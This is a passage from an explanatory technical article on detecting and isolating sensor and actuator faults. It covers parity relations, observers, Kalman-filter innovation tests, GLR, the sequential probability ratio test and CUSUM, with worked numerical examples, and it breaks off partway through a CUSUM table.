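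Gustafsson finds the same trade-off in a simulated electric motor with angle and speed sensors, whose residuals have the same form as r₁ and r₂. The two possible faults were a disturbance in the input voltage and an offset in the speed sensor. With a two-sample window, the calculated probability of confusing them was 0.5 percent, and it fell rapidly as the window grew. When the speed sensor's noise variance was ten times as large, the probability rose to 5 percent, but a longer window could offset the increase. These figures assume an exact model, and a longer window does not average out a persistent model error.

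### Structured residuals

A nonzero residual shows that something is wrong, but isolating the fault requires residuals that respond to different faults. In *Partial PCA-Based Optimal Structured Residual Design for Fault Isolation*, Cao and Gertler define structured residuals as a set in which each residual responds only to its own subset of faults. The pattern of zero and nonzero residuals then serves as a code for the fault.

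To make a residual independent of a sensor, a designer can treat that sensor's errors as further unknowns and choose weights that cancel them along with the state. This uses up readings, so the window may have to grow. The residual r₂ already leaves out the position sensor. Leaving out the speed sensor takes three samples:

r₃(k) = y_p(k+2) − 2y_p(k+1) + y_p(k) − 0.01 u(k).

This combines the earlier residuals as r₁(k+1) − r₁(k) + 0.1r₂(k), so that the speed readings cancel. The residual r₁ contains no command, so it does not depend on the motor. In the following incidence table, 1 means a fault can affect the residual and 0 means it cannot.

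| Residual | Position sensor | Speed sensor | Motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| r₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| r₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Chow treats this as a generalised vote. If a relation holds, the software treats every component in it as working. The faulty component is the one common to all the violated relations. For example, if r₁ and r₂ are nonzero and r₃ is zero, the speed sensor is faulty. For this to work, every component must appear in at least one relation and be absent from at least one other.

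If only one fault can occur, r₁ and r₂ are enough in principle, because the table's columns already differ in those two rows. The third residual guards against a missed response. If a speed bias triggers r₂ but is too small to push r₁ over its threshold, r₁ and r₂ alone give 0, 1, which is the code for a motor fault. All three residuals give 0, 1, 0, which matches no column and so shows that the evidence is incomplete. For this reason, Cao and Gertler recommend codes with equal numbers of zeros in different places.

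Timing can also cause a misdiagnosis. A speed fault affects r₂ one sample before it affects r₁, and Chow warns that a program that decides too quickly will attribute the fault to the actuator (here, the motor). For a constant speed bias, r₂ has returned to zero by the time r₁ responds. The program must therefore store recent alarms instead of reading the code from a single sample. If it misses the brief response in r₂, the code is 1, 0, 0, which rules out the motor but doesn't show which sensor is faulty, as in the earlier case of drift and bias.

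A 1 in the table can also represent a weak response. If the motor delivers 0.5 m/s² too much acceleration, r₃ changes by only 5 mm, while position noise of 1 cm gives r₃ a standard deviation of about 2.4 cm. Cao and Gertler tried giving up some of the zeros to strengthen the weakest response. In one simulated system with four variables, reducing the zeros from two per residual to one raised the weakest response from 0.13 to 0.23. In another, the same change lowered it from 0.53 to 0.47, so designers have to check each case.

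In pipelines, extra relations between measurements can help tell faults apart. *Robust Fault Diagnosis for Pipelines* (2014) starts with three residuals, one of which is the flow in minus the flow out. It reports that these could isolate leaks and flowmeter faults, but pump faults and pressure-sensor faults produced the same code. Adding two relations that eliminate the unknown pressure halfway along the pipe gave every fault its own code, again assuming one fault at a time.

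Designers can also isolate a fault by the relative sizes of the residuals, which define a direction in parity space. Gustafsson used this approach in a simulation of an F-16 fighter with six possible faults and only four residuals. Most faults produced residuals in clearly different directions. But faults in the forward-speed sensor and the forward-acceleration actuator produced residuals in almost the same direction, and the calculated chance of mistaking the sensor fault for the actuator fault was 40 percent.

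### Choosing relations that survive a wrong model

So far the model has been exact. Errors in the model affect some relations much more than others. Suppose friction reduces the robot's speed by 2 percent at every sample and the model omits this. At 1 m/s, r₂ is then −0.02 m/s even without a fault. But r₁ is unaffected, because the speed sensor measures the reduced speed. The only error in r₁ comes from treating speed as constant for 0.1 seconds, which amounts to 2.5 mm at an acceleration of 0.5 m/s².

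Chow makes the same comparison for an aircraft. Engineers know the aerodynamic relation between acceleration and speed only from measurements, and often not very accurately. But acceleration is the rate of change of velocity in any aircraft, so a check based on this definition is much safer than one based on aerodynamics.

For less obvious cases, Chow and Willsky proposed choosing the weights that give the smallest worst-case residual over a range of possible models. Lou, Willsky and Verghese (1983), in *Optimally Robust Redundancy Relations for Failure Detection in Uncertain Systems*, objected that this is a hard nonlinear optimisation problem. The resulting weights depend on the machine's operating point, and each additional relation requires another optimisation.

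The 1985 version of their paper, Lou, Willsky and Verghese (1985), in *Optimally Robust Redundancy Relations for Failure Detection in Uncertain Systems*, replaces all this with one standard matrix calculation. The designer picks several plausible models and, for each model q, builds the stacked matrix O_q. After scaling the state quantities to comparable sizes, the designer places these matrices side by side:

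Z = [O₁ O₂ … O_Q].

An ideal weight vector w would give wᵀZ = 0, so the relation would hold under every model. Usually no such vector exists, so the method finds unit vectors that minimize the sum of the squared entries of wᵀZ. A singular value decomposition of Z, which factors the matrix into perpendicular directions and their sizes, provides all of these vectors. The direction with the smallest singular value gives the most robust relation, and the relations become less robust as the singular values increase.

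If friction removes between 0 and 10 percent of the robot's speed per sample, the two extremes can serve as the models. The calculation here uses a two-sample window, ignores commands, and treats 1 metre and 1 m/s as typical sizes. r₁ ranks first, with a singular value of exactly zero. The second relation is close to y_v(k+1) − 0.95y_v(k) and has a singular value of about 0.05. When the robot coasts at 1 m/s, this relation is wrong by 0.05 m/s at either extreme. The original r₂ would be correct without friction but wrong by 0.1 m/s with the most friction.

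Lou and colleagues add noise to the calculation as extra columns of Z and adjust the columns for known commands. They also suggest plotting the total squared error against the number of relations kept. A sharp rise shows where further relations become unreliable. Designers can also use the plot to compare sets of sensors.

Minimising the average error is much easier than minimising the worst case, but the average can hide a bad fit to one plausible model. Robustness is also not enough on its own, because a constant position bias disappears from the robot's most robust residual, r₁, after one sample. Lou and colleagues therefore offer a variant that favours relations that respond to a chosen fault and stay small without one. Unlike the basic method, this variant requires a model of the fault.

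### Satellite navigation

Satellite receivers use the same principle without needing a window of past readings. A receiver measures its distance from each satellite by timing a radio signal. It has to solve for four unknowns: three position coordinates and the error of its own clock. Near an approximate position, the measurements follow

y = G x + f,

where y holds the differences between measured and expected distances, x holds the four corrections, and f holds the errors. Each satellite contributes one row to G. With n satellites in suitable positions, n − 4 independent parity relations remain after eliminating x.

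Engineers call the resulting check receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM. The minimum numbers of satellites, which the US Federal Aviation Administration gives in the FAA's *Chapter 1. Air Navigation*, follow from this count:

| Task | Satellites | Satellites with a barometric altimeter |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a faulty satellite signal | 5 | 4 |
| Identify and exclude it | 6 | 5 |

A receiver needs four satellites to compute a position, and a fifth adds a redundant measurement that can reveal an error. Five satellites are not enough to isolate the error, because leaving out any one of them leaves four measurements, which always fit some position exactly. With six satellites, leaving out one leaves five, which can still disagree, and only the group without the faulty satellite should be consistent. The National Academies' *The Global Positioning System* (1995) says only that six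 satellites may allow this, since the result also depends on the size of the error and the positions of the satellites. A barometric altimeter can replace one of the satellites because it measures height independently.

A newer form of the check compares positions. *Advanced Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring* (2024) describes computing one position from all the satellites and others that each leave out one measurement, then testing how far apart they are. The distance between them shows how much a suspect signal affects the position, which matters more to a pilot than the error in the signal itself.

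The FAA considers onboard RAIM checks critical because ground controllers can take up to two hours to detect and correct a faulty satellite transmission. But it warns that RAIM is only partly effective when a faulty ground device rebroadcasts satellite signals. Such a device can corrupt several measurements at once, and they may still agree on a false position.

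## How do observers and Kalman filters expose a faulty sensor?

An observer is a model that runs on a computer beside the plant. It receives the same commands as the plant and uses the plant's readings to correct its own prediction a little at every sample. The standard form, which engineers call a Luenberger observer, is

x̂(k+1) = A x̂(k) + B u(k) + L r(k), where r(k) = y(k) − C x̂(k).

The first two terms are the model's prediction, and the third corrects it. The designer chooses the gain matrix L, which has nothing to do with the window length L of parity relations. For the robot on a line, a simple choice is a gain of 0.2 for each sensor:

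p̂(k+1) = p̂(k) + 0.1 v̂(k) + 0.2[y_p(k) − p̂(k)]

v̂(k+1) = v̂(k) + 0.1 u(k) + 0.2[y_v(k) − v̂(k)].

At every sample, the correction removes a fifth of the gap between each reading and its estimate. The observer needs the commands but not the rules that produced them. Chen (1995) points out in *Robust Residual Generation for Model-Based Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems* that once the commands are known, the diagnosis problem is the same with or without a feedback controller.

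### What a sensor fault does to the residual

Let e(k) = x(k) − x̂(k) be the error in the estimate, and let the readings contain a sensor fault, so that y(k) = C x(k) + f(k). Subtracting the observer's equation from the plant's gives

e(k+1) = (A − LC) e(k) − L f(k)

r(k) = C e(k) + f(k).

The state and the command cancel out. Without a fault, the error shrinks to zero as long as every eigenvalue of A − LC has magnitude less than 1. Both of the robot's eigenvalues are 0.8, so any error in the starting estimate fades within a few seconds.

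The fault enters these equations twice. It appears directly in the reading, and it also pulls the estimate towards the faulty value, which reduces the residual. If f is constant, the error settles where e(k+1) = e(k), and the residual settles at

r = [I − C(I − A + LC)⁻¹L] f.

For the robot, with gain l_p on the position sensor and l_v on the speed sensor, this works out as

r_p = −0.1 f_v / l_p and r_v = 0.

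A speed bias of 0.3 m/s pushes the position estimate ahead by 3 cm per sample. The gap grows until the correction, which removes one fifth of it at each sample, also reaches 3 cm. The position residual therefore settles at −0.15 metres, five times the bias's effect on the parity residual r₁.

The position bias f_p does not appear in the result. A bias of half a metre gives residuals of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.32 metres at the first three samples, but only about 5 cm after one second, when the estimate is wrong by almost the full half metre. With a position gain of 0.05, the residual would still be 30 cm after one second, but it would also end at zero. No choice of L prevents this, because the model works equally well at 2 metres and at 2.5 metres.

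Chen found the same behaviour in a simulated inverted pendulum, applying an identical fault to each of three sensors in turn. For two of the sensors, the residual roughly followed the shape of the fault. For the third, it returned to zero after a short transient even though the fault was still present, and no gain could prevent this. Passing the residual through a filter with a long memory kept the fault visible. Such a filter also accumulates small model errors, which leads to more false alarms.

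### Giving each fault its own direction

The robot's residual has two components, so it can be drawn as an arrow in a plane. *Failure Accommodation in Linear Systems Through Self-Reorganization* (Beard, 1971) introduced a way to choose L so that the arrow's direction identifies the fault, whatever the fault's size or timing. Jones reworked the theory in 1973, and engineers call the result a Beard–Jones detection filter.

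In the simplest case, the sensors measure every state quantity, and the designer can set L = A − 0.8I, which makes A − LC equal to 0.8I. All components of the error then shrink at the same rate, so the error keeps its direction. If the robot's motor delivers 0.5 m/s² too much acceleration, it adds 0.05 m/s to the speed error at every sample. The residual grows to 0.25 m/s, entirely along the speed axis. The residual from a position-sensor fault likewise stays on the position axis.

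A speed-sensor fault is harder to isolate because its residual changes direction. With a bias of 0.3 m/s, the residual starts on the speed axis at 0.3 m/s, where it looks like a motor fault, and ends on the position axis at −0.15 m, where it looks like a drifting position sensor. Sensor faults in general have this problem because they affect the residual both directly and through L, the observer gain. Chen notes that a detection filter can confine the residual to a line for an actuator fault, but only to a plane for a sensor fault. The robot's residual has only two dimensions, so that plane is the entire residual space.

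With more sensors, the residual has more dimensions and the planes can be further apart. One observer can then isolate several faults, which is the method's main attraction. However, faults without distinct directions need separate filters.

### Banks of observers

Another approach is to run several observers and give each one readings from a different set of sensors. In the dedicated observer scheme, which Clark proposed in 1978, each observer uses a single sensor. In the generalised scheme, each observer uses every sensor except one.

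Suppose the robot has a second speed sensor. An observer that uses only the position sensor can still estimate speed from how the position changes, so three dedicated observers, one per sensor, provide three separate estimates of speed. If speed sensor 1 has a bias of 0.3 m/s, its observer settles 0.3 m/s too high while the other two agree, and the software can find the faulty sensor by majority vote, as it could with three duplicate speed sensors. The software has to compare the estimates with one another because the faulty sensor's observer uses only that sensor, so its own residual fades to zero.

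The next table shows a generalised bank with the same fault. The two observers that use position have gains of 0.2 on each sensor. The third observer does not use position. It estimates only speed, with a gain of 0.1 on each speed sensor. Each cell lists the residuals in the same order as the readings, in metres for position and metres per second for speed.

| Observer | Readings used | At onset | After 1 second | Settled |
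|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without position | Speed 1, speed 2 | 0.30, 0 | 0.17, −0.13 | 0.15, −0.15 |
| Without speed 1 | Position, speed 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Without speed 2 | Position, speed 1 | 0, 0.30 | −0.09, 0.03 | −0.15, 0 |

Only the observer that leaves out speed sensor 1 has no residual, so speed sensor 1 is faulty. The controller can use this observer's estimate, which the fault does not affect. If the position sensor drifted instead, only the observer that leaves out position would have no residual. A motor fault would produce residuals in all three observers, because they all use the command.

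In the last row, the fault appears first in the speed residual, then within about a second in the position residual instead. A program that monitored only the speed residual would detect the fault briefly and then lose it.

Chen prefers the generalised scheme because a dedicated residual must be insensitive to every fault but one, which usually leaves no freedom to make it robust to model errors. But the generalised scheme assumes that only one fault occurs at a time. If speed sensor 1 and the position sensor both drifted, all three observers would use at least one bad reading, and the result would look like a motor fault.

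### Cancelling a disturbance

Disturbances can trigger the whole bank too. If the robot rolls onto a slope that slows it by 0.5 m/s², every observer's speed residual moves to −0.25 m/s, although every sensor is healthy. An unknown-input observer removes this effect without measuring the slope. It requires the designer to know which state quantities the disturbance acts on, but not how large the disturbance is. The plant model becomes

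x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + E d(k),

where d(k) is the unknown disturbance and E describes where it enters. For the slope, E is the column (0, 0.1), because gravity changes the speed directly and the position only through the speed. Chen uses an observer of the form

z(k+1) = F z(k) + T B u(k) + K y(k)

x̂(k) = z(k) + H y(k),

where z is the observer's internal state. The designer chooses H so that (I − HC)E = 0, which cancels the disturbance, and sets T = I − HC. The remaining matrices F and K then make the rest of the error fade.

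Chen proves that such an observer exists if and only if two conditions hold. First, CE must have the same rank as E, which means that the readings show every independent disturbance directly. An observer therefore cannot cancel more independent disturbances than it has independent sensors. Second, any part of the state that the readings do not reveal after the cancellation must settle by itself.

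For the robot, the recipe gives H the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). With the same correction of one fifth, the observer reduces to

p̂(k+1) = p̂(k) + 0.1 y_v(k) + 0.2[y_p(k) − p̂(k)], with v̂(k) = y_v(k).

This observer takes the speed straight from the sensor instead of predicting it from the command, so the slope no longer affects the residuals. A speed bias of 0.3 m/s still produces a position residual of −0.15 m. But the speed residual is now always zero, which leaves the position residual as the only check. The observer also can't detect a motor fault, because a motor fault acts on the robot in the same way as a slope.

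### Kalman filters and their innovations

So far the gains have been arbitrary. A Kalman filter is an observer that calculates its gain from the expected noise. The model now includes random disturbances w(k) with covariance Q and sensor noise n(k) with covariance R:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + w(k)

y(k) = C x(k) + n(k).

Let P be the covariance of the error in the predicted state. The filter's residual, which engineers call the innovation, is the reading minus the filter's one-step prediction of it:

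γ(k) = y(k) − C x̂(k).

The residual's covariance is S = CPCᵀ + R, the uncertainty of the prediction plus the noise in the reading. The gain is L = APCᵀS⁻¹, so the filter corrects its estimate more when its prediction is uncertain and less when the sensor is noisy. After each sample, P becomes APAᵀ + Q − LSLᵀ. None of these quantities depends on the readings, so the designer can calculate S before the machine runs.

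When the model is right and the sensors are healthy, the innovations average zero and are white, meaning that each is uncorrelated with all earlier ones. They are white because a Kalman filter makes the best possible linear prediction. If positive innovations tended to follow positive ones, another linear filter could use the last innovation to predict the next reading more accurately, which would contradict the Kalman filter's optimality.

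When the sensors are healthy, the innovations therefore have zero mean, a known covariance S and no correlation over time. Mehra and Peschon proposed in 1971 to detect faults by testing whether the innovations depart from this behaviour. A bias moves their average away from zero and makes successive innovations resemble one another. A sensor that has only become noisier leaves the average at zero but makes the innovations larger than expected from S.

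The usual measure of size is the normalised innovation squared,

q(k) = γ(k)ᵀ S⁻¹ γ(k).

The statistic q combines the innovations from all the sensors into one number without units. Suppose the robot's healthy innovations have standard deviations of 2 cm in position and 0.06 m/s in speed and are uncorrelated. An innovation of 4 cm and 0.06 m/s then gives q = 2² + 1² = 5. With Gaussian noise, q follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are readings, so the healthy average here is 2. A single value of 5 is unremarkable, but a long run of such values would be unusual.

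The best filter for prediction is not always the best for detection, because a good filter quickly adjusts its estimate to a faulty reading. *On the optimality of Kalman Filter for Fault Detection* (Zhou and Zhu, 2023) compared Kalman innovations with the residual from a model that ran without correction, using 5,000 simulated runs of a small linear system. False alarms occurred on about 1 percent of healthy samples. The table gives the share of faulty samples that each test flagged.

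| Fault | Kalman, one sample at a time | Kalman, summed over about 2,000 samples | Uncorrected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 1.4% | 75% | 80% |
| Drift | 1.5% | 37% | 61% |
| Sine wave | 1.8% | 85% | 1% |

After a step fault, the Kalman innovation had a large peak and then fell sharply. That peak is enough for a system that records the first alarm, but not for one that needs the alarm to persist. The uncorrected model did well on steps and drifts because its predictions were not adjusted towards the faulty reading. However, it suits only plants that settle by themselves, as this simulated one did. For the robot on a line, small speed disturbances would add up until the uncorrected prediction was useless.

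### A bank of filters weighted by Bayes' rule

A large innovation shows that the healthy model fits badly, but not which faulty model would fit better. Alan Willsky's lecture in the AGARD series describes two ways to find out. One is the multiple-model method, which runs a Kalman filter for each hypothesis, such as "all sensors healthy" or "the speed sensor has a bias of 0.3 m/s", and calculates each hypothesis's probability.

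The hypotheses differ only in their models. The designer models a dead sensor by setting its row of C to zero, a biased sensor by adding a constant to its reading, and an erratic sensor by increasing its noise variance in R.

After each sample, the software updates the probability pᵢ of hypothesis i by Bayes' rule:

pᵢ(k+1) = gᵢ pᵢ(k) / Σⱼ gⱼ pⱼ(k).

Here gᵢ is the probability density that filter i had assigned to the new reading:

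gᵢ = exp(−qᵢ/2) / √((2π)ᵐ det Sᵢ),

where m is the number of readings and qᵢ is the filter's normalised innovation squared. A filter that predicts well has a small qᵢ and gains probability at the expense of the others.

For example, suppose the sensor starts with a 1 percent probability of being biased and a 99 percent probability of being healthy. After the fault, the healthy filter has q = 6 at each sample and the biased filter has q = 2, with equal S. Each sample then multiplies the odds of a bias by e^((6−2)/2), or about 7.4. The probability of a bias rises to 7 percent after one sample, 36 percent after two, 80 percent after three and 97 percent after four.

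This calculation assumes that one hypothesis has been true all along, but a fault is a switch from one hypothesis to another. During a long healthy period, the probability of a bias can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the old value, so the probability then stays at zero. Willsky prevents this by setting a lower limit on every probability. A higher limit shortens the delay. If the odds grow 7.4-fold with each sample, they take about 18 samples to reach even odds from 10⁻¹⁵ but only four from 10⁻³. In practice, though, Willsky found that the exact limit made little difference.

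A filter with the wrong model can also build up a large error in its estimate, so that it predicts poorly even after its model becomes correct. Whenever a filter's probability falls below a limit such as 1 percent, Willsky resets its estimate to that of the most probable filter.

A full treatment would need a separate filter for every possible sequence of healthy and faulty periods. With four models and ten samples, there are 4¹⁰ sequences, or about a million. Allowing only one switch from healthy to faulty greatly reduces the number of sequences, but that number still grows with time, so the software must discard unlikely sequences as it runs.

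### Matching innovations to fault signatures

The generalised likelihood ratio method, or GLR, needs only one Kalman filter, built for healthy operation. It relies on the fact that in a linear system, a fault simply adds its own pattern to the innovations. If a fault of size b begins at sample θ, then

γ(k) = γ₀(k) + b·s(k, θ),

where γ₀ is the healthy white innovation and s is the fault's signature, the response to a fault of size 1. The designer can calculate s in advance from the same equations that gave the observer's residual. For each fault type and start time, the software then calculates

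D = Σ s(j, θ)ᵀ S⁻¹ γ(j)

a = Σ s(j, θ)ᵀ S⁻¹ s(j, θ),

with both sums running from the start of the fault to the present. D measures how closely the innovations match the signature, and a measures how much information the data could contain about such a fault. The best estimate of the fault's size is D/a, and its score, the generalised likelihood ratio, is D²/a. When there is no fault, the score averages 1.

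Suppose the robot's filter has the gains of 0.2 used earlier and position innovations with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Three innovations arrive that look too large:

| Sample | Position innovation (m) | Signature of a 1 m bias | Signature of a 1 m/s drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.18 |

For a bias, D = (0.06 × 1 + 0.03 × 0.8 + 0.04 × 0.64)/0.0004 = 274 and a = (1² + 0.8² + 0.64²)/0.0004 = 5,124. The estimated bias is 274/5,124, or 5.3 cm, and the score is 14.7. A drift that began at the same sample scores only 6.1. But if the earlier innovations were zero, a drift that began two samples earlier would score 11.8. The software therefore has to search over start times as well as fault types, and three samples are barely enough to distinguish the bias from the earlier drift.

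The number of possible fault start times grows with every sample, so the software usually searches only a sliding window of recent ones. There is too little data to judge very recent start times, and collecting more data adds almost nothing for very old ones.

Before building anything, designers can also use the signatures to predict which faults the software will confuse. If two signatures are nearly proportional, no processing will separate the faults reliably, and the machine needs another sensor.

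Willsky considers the correlations in GLR to need far less computation than extra Kalman filters, and engineers can add them to a machine's existing filter. GLR models faults only as added errors, while the multiple-model method also allows changes in the model's matrices. This restriction matters less in practice than it seems, because a scale-factor error looks like a bias that varies with the measured quantity. Willsky reports that a GLR detector designed for biases detected such errors very well. The estimated size of the "bias" is meaningless in that case, but the software can still identify the faulty sensor.

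### Estimating the bias as an added state

Both methods treat a fault as one of several hypotheses. A simpler option is to assume that a bias may always be present and let the filter estimate it together with the position and speed. To do this for the robot's speed sensor, the designer adds the bias b to the state:

p(k+1) = p(k) + 0.1 v(k)

v(k+1) = v(k) + 0.1 u(k)

b(k+1) = b(k),

with readings y_p = p and y_v = v + b. If the position reading rises by 0.1 metres per sample while the speed sensor reads 1.3 m/s, the filter can work out that the speed is 1 m/s and the bias is 0.3 m/s. A large b̂ indicates a fault, and the controller can subtract it from the reading and carry on.

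If the model holds b exactly constant, the uncertainty the filter computes for b keeps shrinking, and the filter responds more and more slowly to a new fault. Designers therefore add a small random disturbance to the third equation. A larger disturbance lets b̂ follow a change faster but also makes b̂ noisier.

The method works only if the bias is observable, meaning that the readings determine it. With a bias b on the position sensor, the position and velocity readings are y_p = p + b and y_v = v. Adding a metre to p and subtracting it from b changes neither reading, now or later, so data collected after the fault begins cannot separate p from b. A filter can still respond to the jump when the fault begins, but its noise settings determine how much of the jump it assigns to the bias. Gustafsson describes using observability to decide which faults can be diagnosed.

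Each added state also gives the filter another estimate it can adjust to fit a discrepancy. If the designer adds a state for the speed sensor's bias and the position sensor then drifts, the filter can attribute the drift to the speed sensor. Designers should therefore add states only for faults they have reason to expect.

### The link between observers and parity relations

All these methods use the same information as parity relations. For the robot, where C = I, substituting x̂(k) = y(k) − r(k) into the observer's equation gives

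r(k+1) = (A − L) r(k) + ρ(k),

where ρ(k) is the column containing the parity residuals r₁(k) and r₂(k). The observer's residual is a running sum of parity residuals, and A − L determines how quickly old ones fade.

If L = A, the observer's residual equals the parity residuals one sample later, with nothing carried over from earlier samples. Engineers call this a dead-beat observer because it eliminates any estimation error in the shortest possible time. If L = 0, the observer becomes the uncorrected prediction, and the contributions of past parity residuals do not fade. With L = A − 0.8I, each parity residual's contribution shrinks to 80 percent of its previous value at every further sample. A constant position bias therefore appears in r₁ for one sample but lasts for about a second in the observer's residual.

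The same holds for linear plants in general. Chen describes the parity approach as equivalent to a dead-beat observer, and the residual of any other observer as the parity residual passed through a further filter. Gustafsson reaches a similar result for Kalman filters. Over a window of samples, the filter's prediction errors reduce to a residual that does not depend on the initial state, so it belongs to the parity space. If there are no unknown disturbances to remove, it also has as many components as the full parity residual.

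Chen concludes that observers give the designer more flexibility, although a designer can obtain the same result by filtering a parity residual afterwards. Neither method can reveal a fault that leaves no trace in the readings and commands. The designer can change how long a fault affects the residual and how much noise the residual accumulates in that time.

### Nonlinear plants

Real machines rarely follow a linear model over their whole range. The usual remedy is the extended Kalman filter, which predicts with the nonlinear equations. At every time step, it recalculates A and C by linearizing those equations around the current estimate. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* by Gammelli and colleagues covers such extensions, along with particle filters, which represent the estimate by many sample states instead of a mean and a covariance.

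Linearisation weakens the guarantees, because the innovations of an extended filter are only roughly white and S no longer describes them exactly. Willsky compares linearisation errors to added noise. They raise the residuals of even the best-fitting filter, so hypotheses have to differ more before the software can separate them. Non-Gaussian noise seems to matter less. Willsky found that the Gaussian formula for gᵢ lost almost no performance in several applications where the noise was clearly not Gaussian.

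Model errors can also cause the wrong sensor to be identified as faulty, as Chen showed with a nonlinear simulation of a jet engine. A detection filter based on a linear model monitored six readings. Chen gave three of the sensors a 2 percent offset, one at a time, and measured the residual's distance from each sensor's plane on a scale from 0 to 1. When the high-pressure rotor's speed sensor was faulty, the residual was 0.96 from that sensor's plane and 0.71 from the fuel-flow sensor's, so the software would have identified the fuel-flow sensor as faulty.

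To correct this, Chen treated the missing second-order terms as an unknown disturbance and estimated its directions from the simulation's steady states. A detection filter that cancelled these directions gave distances of 0.002 from the correct plane and 0.021 from the fuel-flow sensor's plane. The other two faults were also closest to their own planes. The improvement is large, but a gap of 0.02 leaves little room for noise, and Chen tested the correction on the same simulation used to derive it.

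The method is more reliable when the nonlinear term enters the model in a known place. In a simulated chemical reactor, the reaction rate depends exponentially on temperature but acts on the state in one fixed direction. Chen cancelled this term with two unknown-input observers, one for the reactant inputs and one for the coolant input. Their residuals stayed near zero for four hours of simulated operation, then correctly separated faults in the reactant supply from a 2 percent fault in the coolant. They still did so after Chen changed the reactor's parameters without updating the observers.

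For practical systems, Willsky advises designers to find the most reliable relation for each sensor and build a small filter around it, rather than use one complete model of the machine. For an aircraft's accelerometers, the aerodynamic model then serves only to catch large faults quickly.

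## When does a residual justify an alarm?

Noise makes residuals nonzero even when every sensor is healthy, so the software needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. The simplest rule compares each new residual with a fixed threshold. If noise alone crosses the threshold on 1 percent of samples, a system that takes 50 samples a second will raise a false alarm every two seconds on average.

Wheeler, Seiler and colleagues, in *Performance Analysis of Fault Detection Systems*, calculated how such a rule would perform on two duplicate altimeters read 20 times a second. With a threshold of 9 metres, it would flag 99.95 percent of faulty samples, but also 2.7 percent of healthy ones, or about one every 1.8 seconds. They chose the numbers to illustrate the calculation, but the problem is general, because frequent sampling gives noise many chances to exceed the threshold.

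A higher threshold reduces false alarms but slows detection. At 50 Hz, one false alarm an hour means that a healthy sensor's residual crosses the threshold once in 180,000 samples. If the noise is Gaussian and the bias has a known sign, this puts the threshold at 4.4σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the residual when the sensor is healthy. A bias that shifts the residual by 1σ then makes it cross the threshold on about one sample in 2,900, so the average detection delay is about a minute.

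A counter like those in voting systems helps. If the software raises an alarm only after three consecutive crossings of the 1 percent threshold, false alarms occur about once every 5.6 hours and the 1σ shift takes 28 seconds to detect. But a counter treats a residual just below the threshold as if it were zero. Better tests add up the evidence from every sample.

### Tests over a window

The chi-squared test over a window uses the normalised innovation squared, q(k), which measures the size of a Kalman filter's residuals. It adds the last N values,

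J(k) = q(k) + q(k−1) + … + q(k−N+1),

and raises an alarm when J exceeds a limit. With m sensors and a correct model, J follows a chi-squared distribution with Nm degrees of freedom, which gives the limit for any chosen false-alarm rate. For one sensor and 50 samples, a healthy J averages 50 and exceeds 76 only 1 percent of the time. A lasting shift of 1σ raises the average to 100.

The test responds to biases of either sign, and to a sensor that has only become noisier. But squaring discards the sign of each residual, which makes small biases hard to detect. A shift of 0.1σ raises the average of J from 50 to 50.5, an increase of a twentieth of J's standard deviation. The same shift moves the plain average of the 50 residuals by 0.7 of that average's standard deviation.

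Longer windows detect smaller faults. In Zhou and Zhu's simulations of step faults, a window of about 2,000 samples flagged 75 percent of faulty samples. A window of 100 with the same false-alarm rate flagged 6 percent, and one of about 10 flagged 2 percent. But the longest window was slow to respond to a drift. Its first alarm came, on average, 2,878 samples after the fault began.

The F-8 used a plain average to notice that two duplicate sensors disagreed. Deckert (1983), in *Analytic Redundancy Management Mechanization and Flight Data Analysis*, explains how to choose the window. The designer first picks the smallest bias B worth isolating, such as 0.2 g for an accelerometer. The software averages the difference between the two readings over N samples and compares it with ¾B. This threshold lies midway between B, which the test should catch, and ½B, which it should ignore, so the two errors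 are equally likely. To keep each near 1 in 10,000, Deckert made the gap of ¼B equal to 3.65 standard deviations of the average:

¼B = 3.65 σ√(2/N), which gives N ≈ 426(σ/B)².

Here σ is the noise of a single sensor. The F-8's windows came out at 2 to 10 samples, or 0.12 to 0.6 seconds.

### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

A fixed window takes as long over an obvious fault as over a doubtful one. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Let x(k) be the residual divided by σ, and let δ be the shift that the fault would cause, also in units of σ. For Gaussian noise, each sample contributes

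ℓ(k) = δ[x(k) − δ/2].

This is the logarithm of a ratio: how probable the residual is if the sensor is faulty, divided by how probable it is if the sensor is healthy. The software keeps a running total,

G(k) = G(k−1) + ℓ(k),

and applies these rules after every sample:

- If G ≥ ln[(1 − β)/α], declare the sensor faulty.
- If G ≤ ln[β/(1 − α)], declare it healthy.
- Otherwise, take another sample.

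Here α is the acceptable probability of declaring a healthy sensor faulty, and β that of declaring a faulty sensor healthy. If both are 1 in 10,000, the limits are +9.2 and −9.2. With δ = 1, the total rises by an average of 0.5 per sample if the sensor is faulty and falls by the same amount if it is healthy, so a decision takes about 18 samples. A fixed window with the same error probabilities would need 55 samples.

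Deckert chose this test for the F-8 because no other test with the same error probabilities needs fewer samples on average. Unlike the multiple-model method, it also needs no prior probability of a fault.

The test assumes that the sensor was either faulty or healthy from the first sample, so it is unsuitable for continuous monitoring. If the software ignored the lower limit and kept adding, an hour of healthy operation at 50 Hz would take G down to about −90,000. A 1σ fault would then take another hour to bring G back to zero.

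### The CUSUM test

E. S. Page's cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, of 1954 solves this by never letting the total fall below zero:

W(k) = max(0, W(k−1) + ℓ(k)).

The software raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. In effect, it restarts Wald's test whenever the evidence favours a healthy sensor. In the following example, δ = 1, so each sample adds x − 0.5 to W. A bias begins at sample 4, and h is 4 to keep the table short.

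| Sample | Residual x, in units of σ | ℓ | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 7 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 2.8 |
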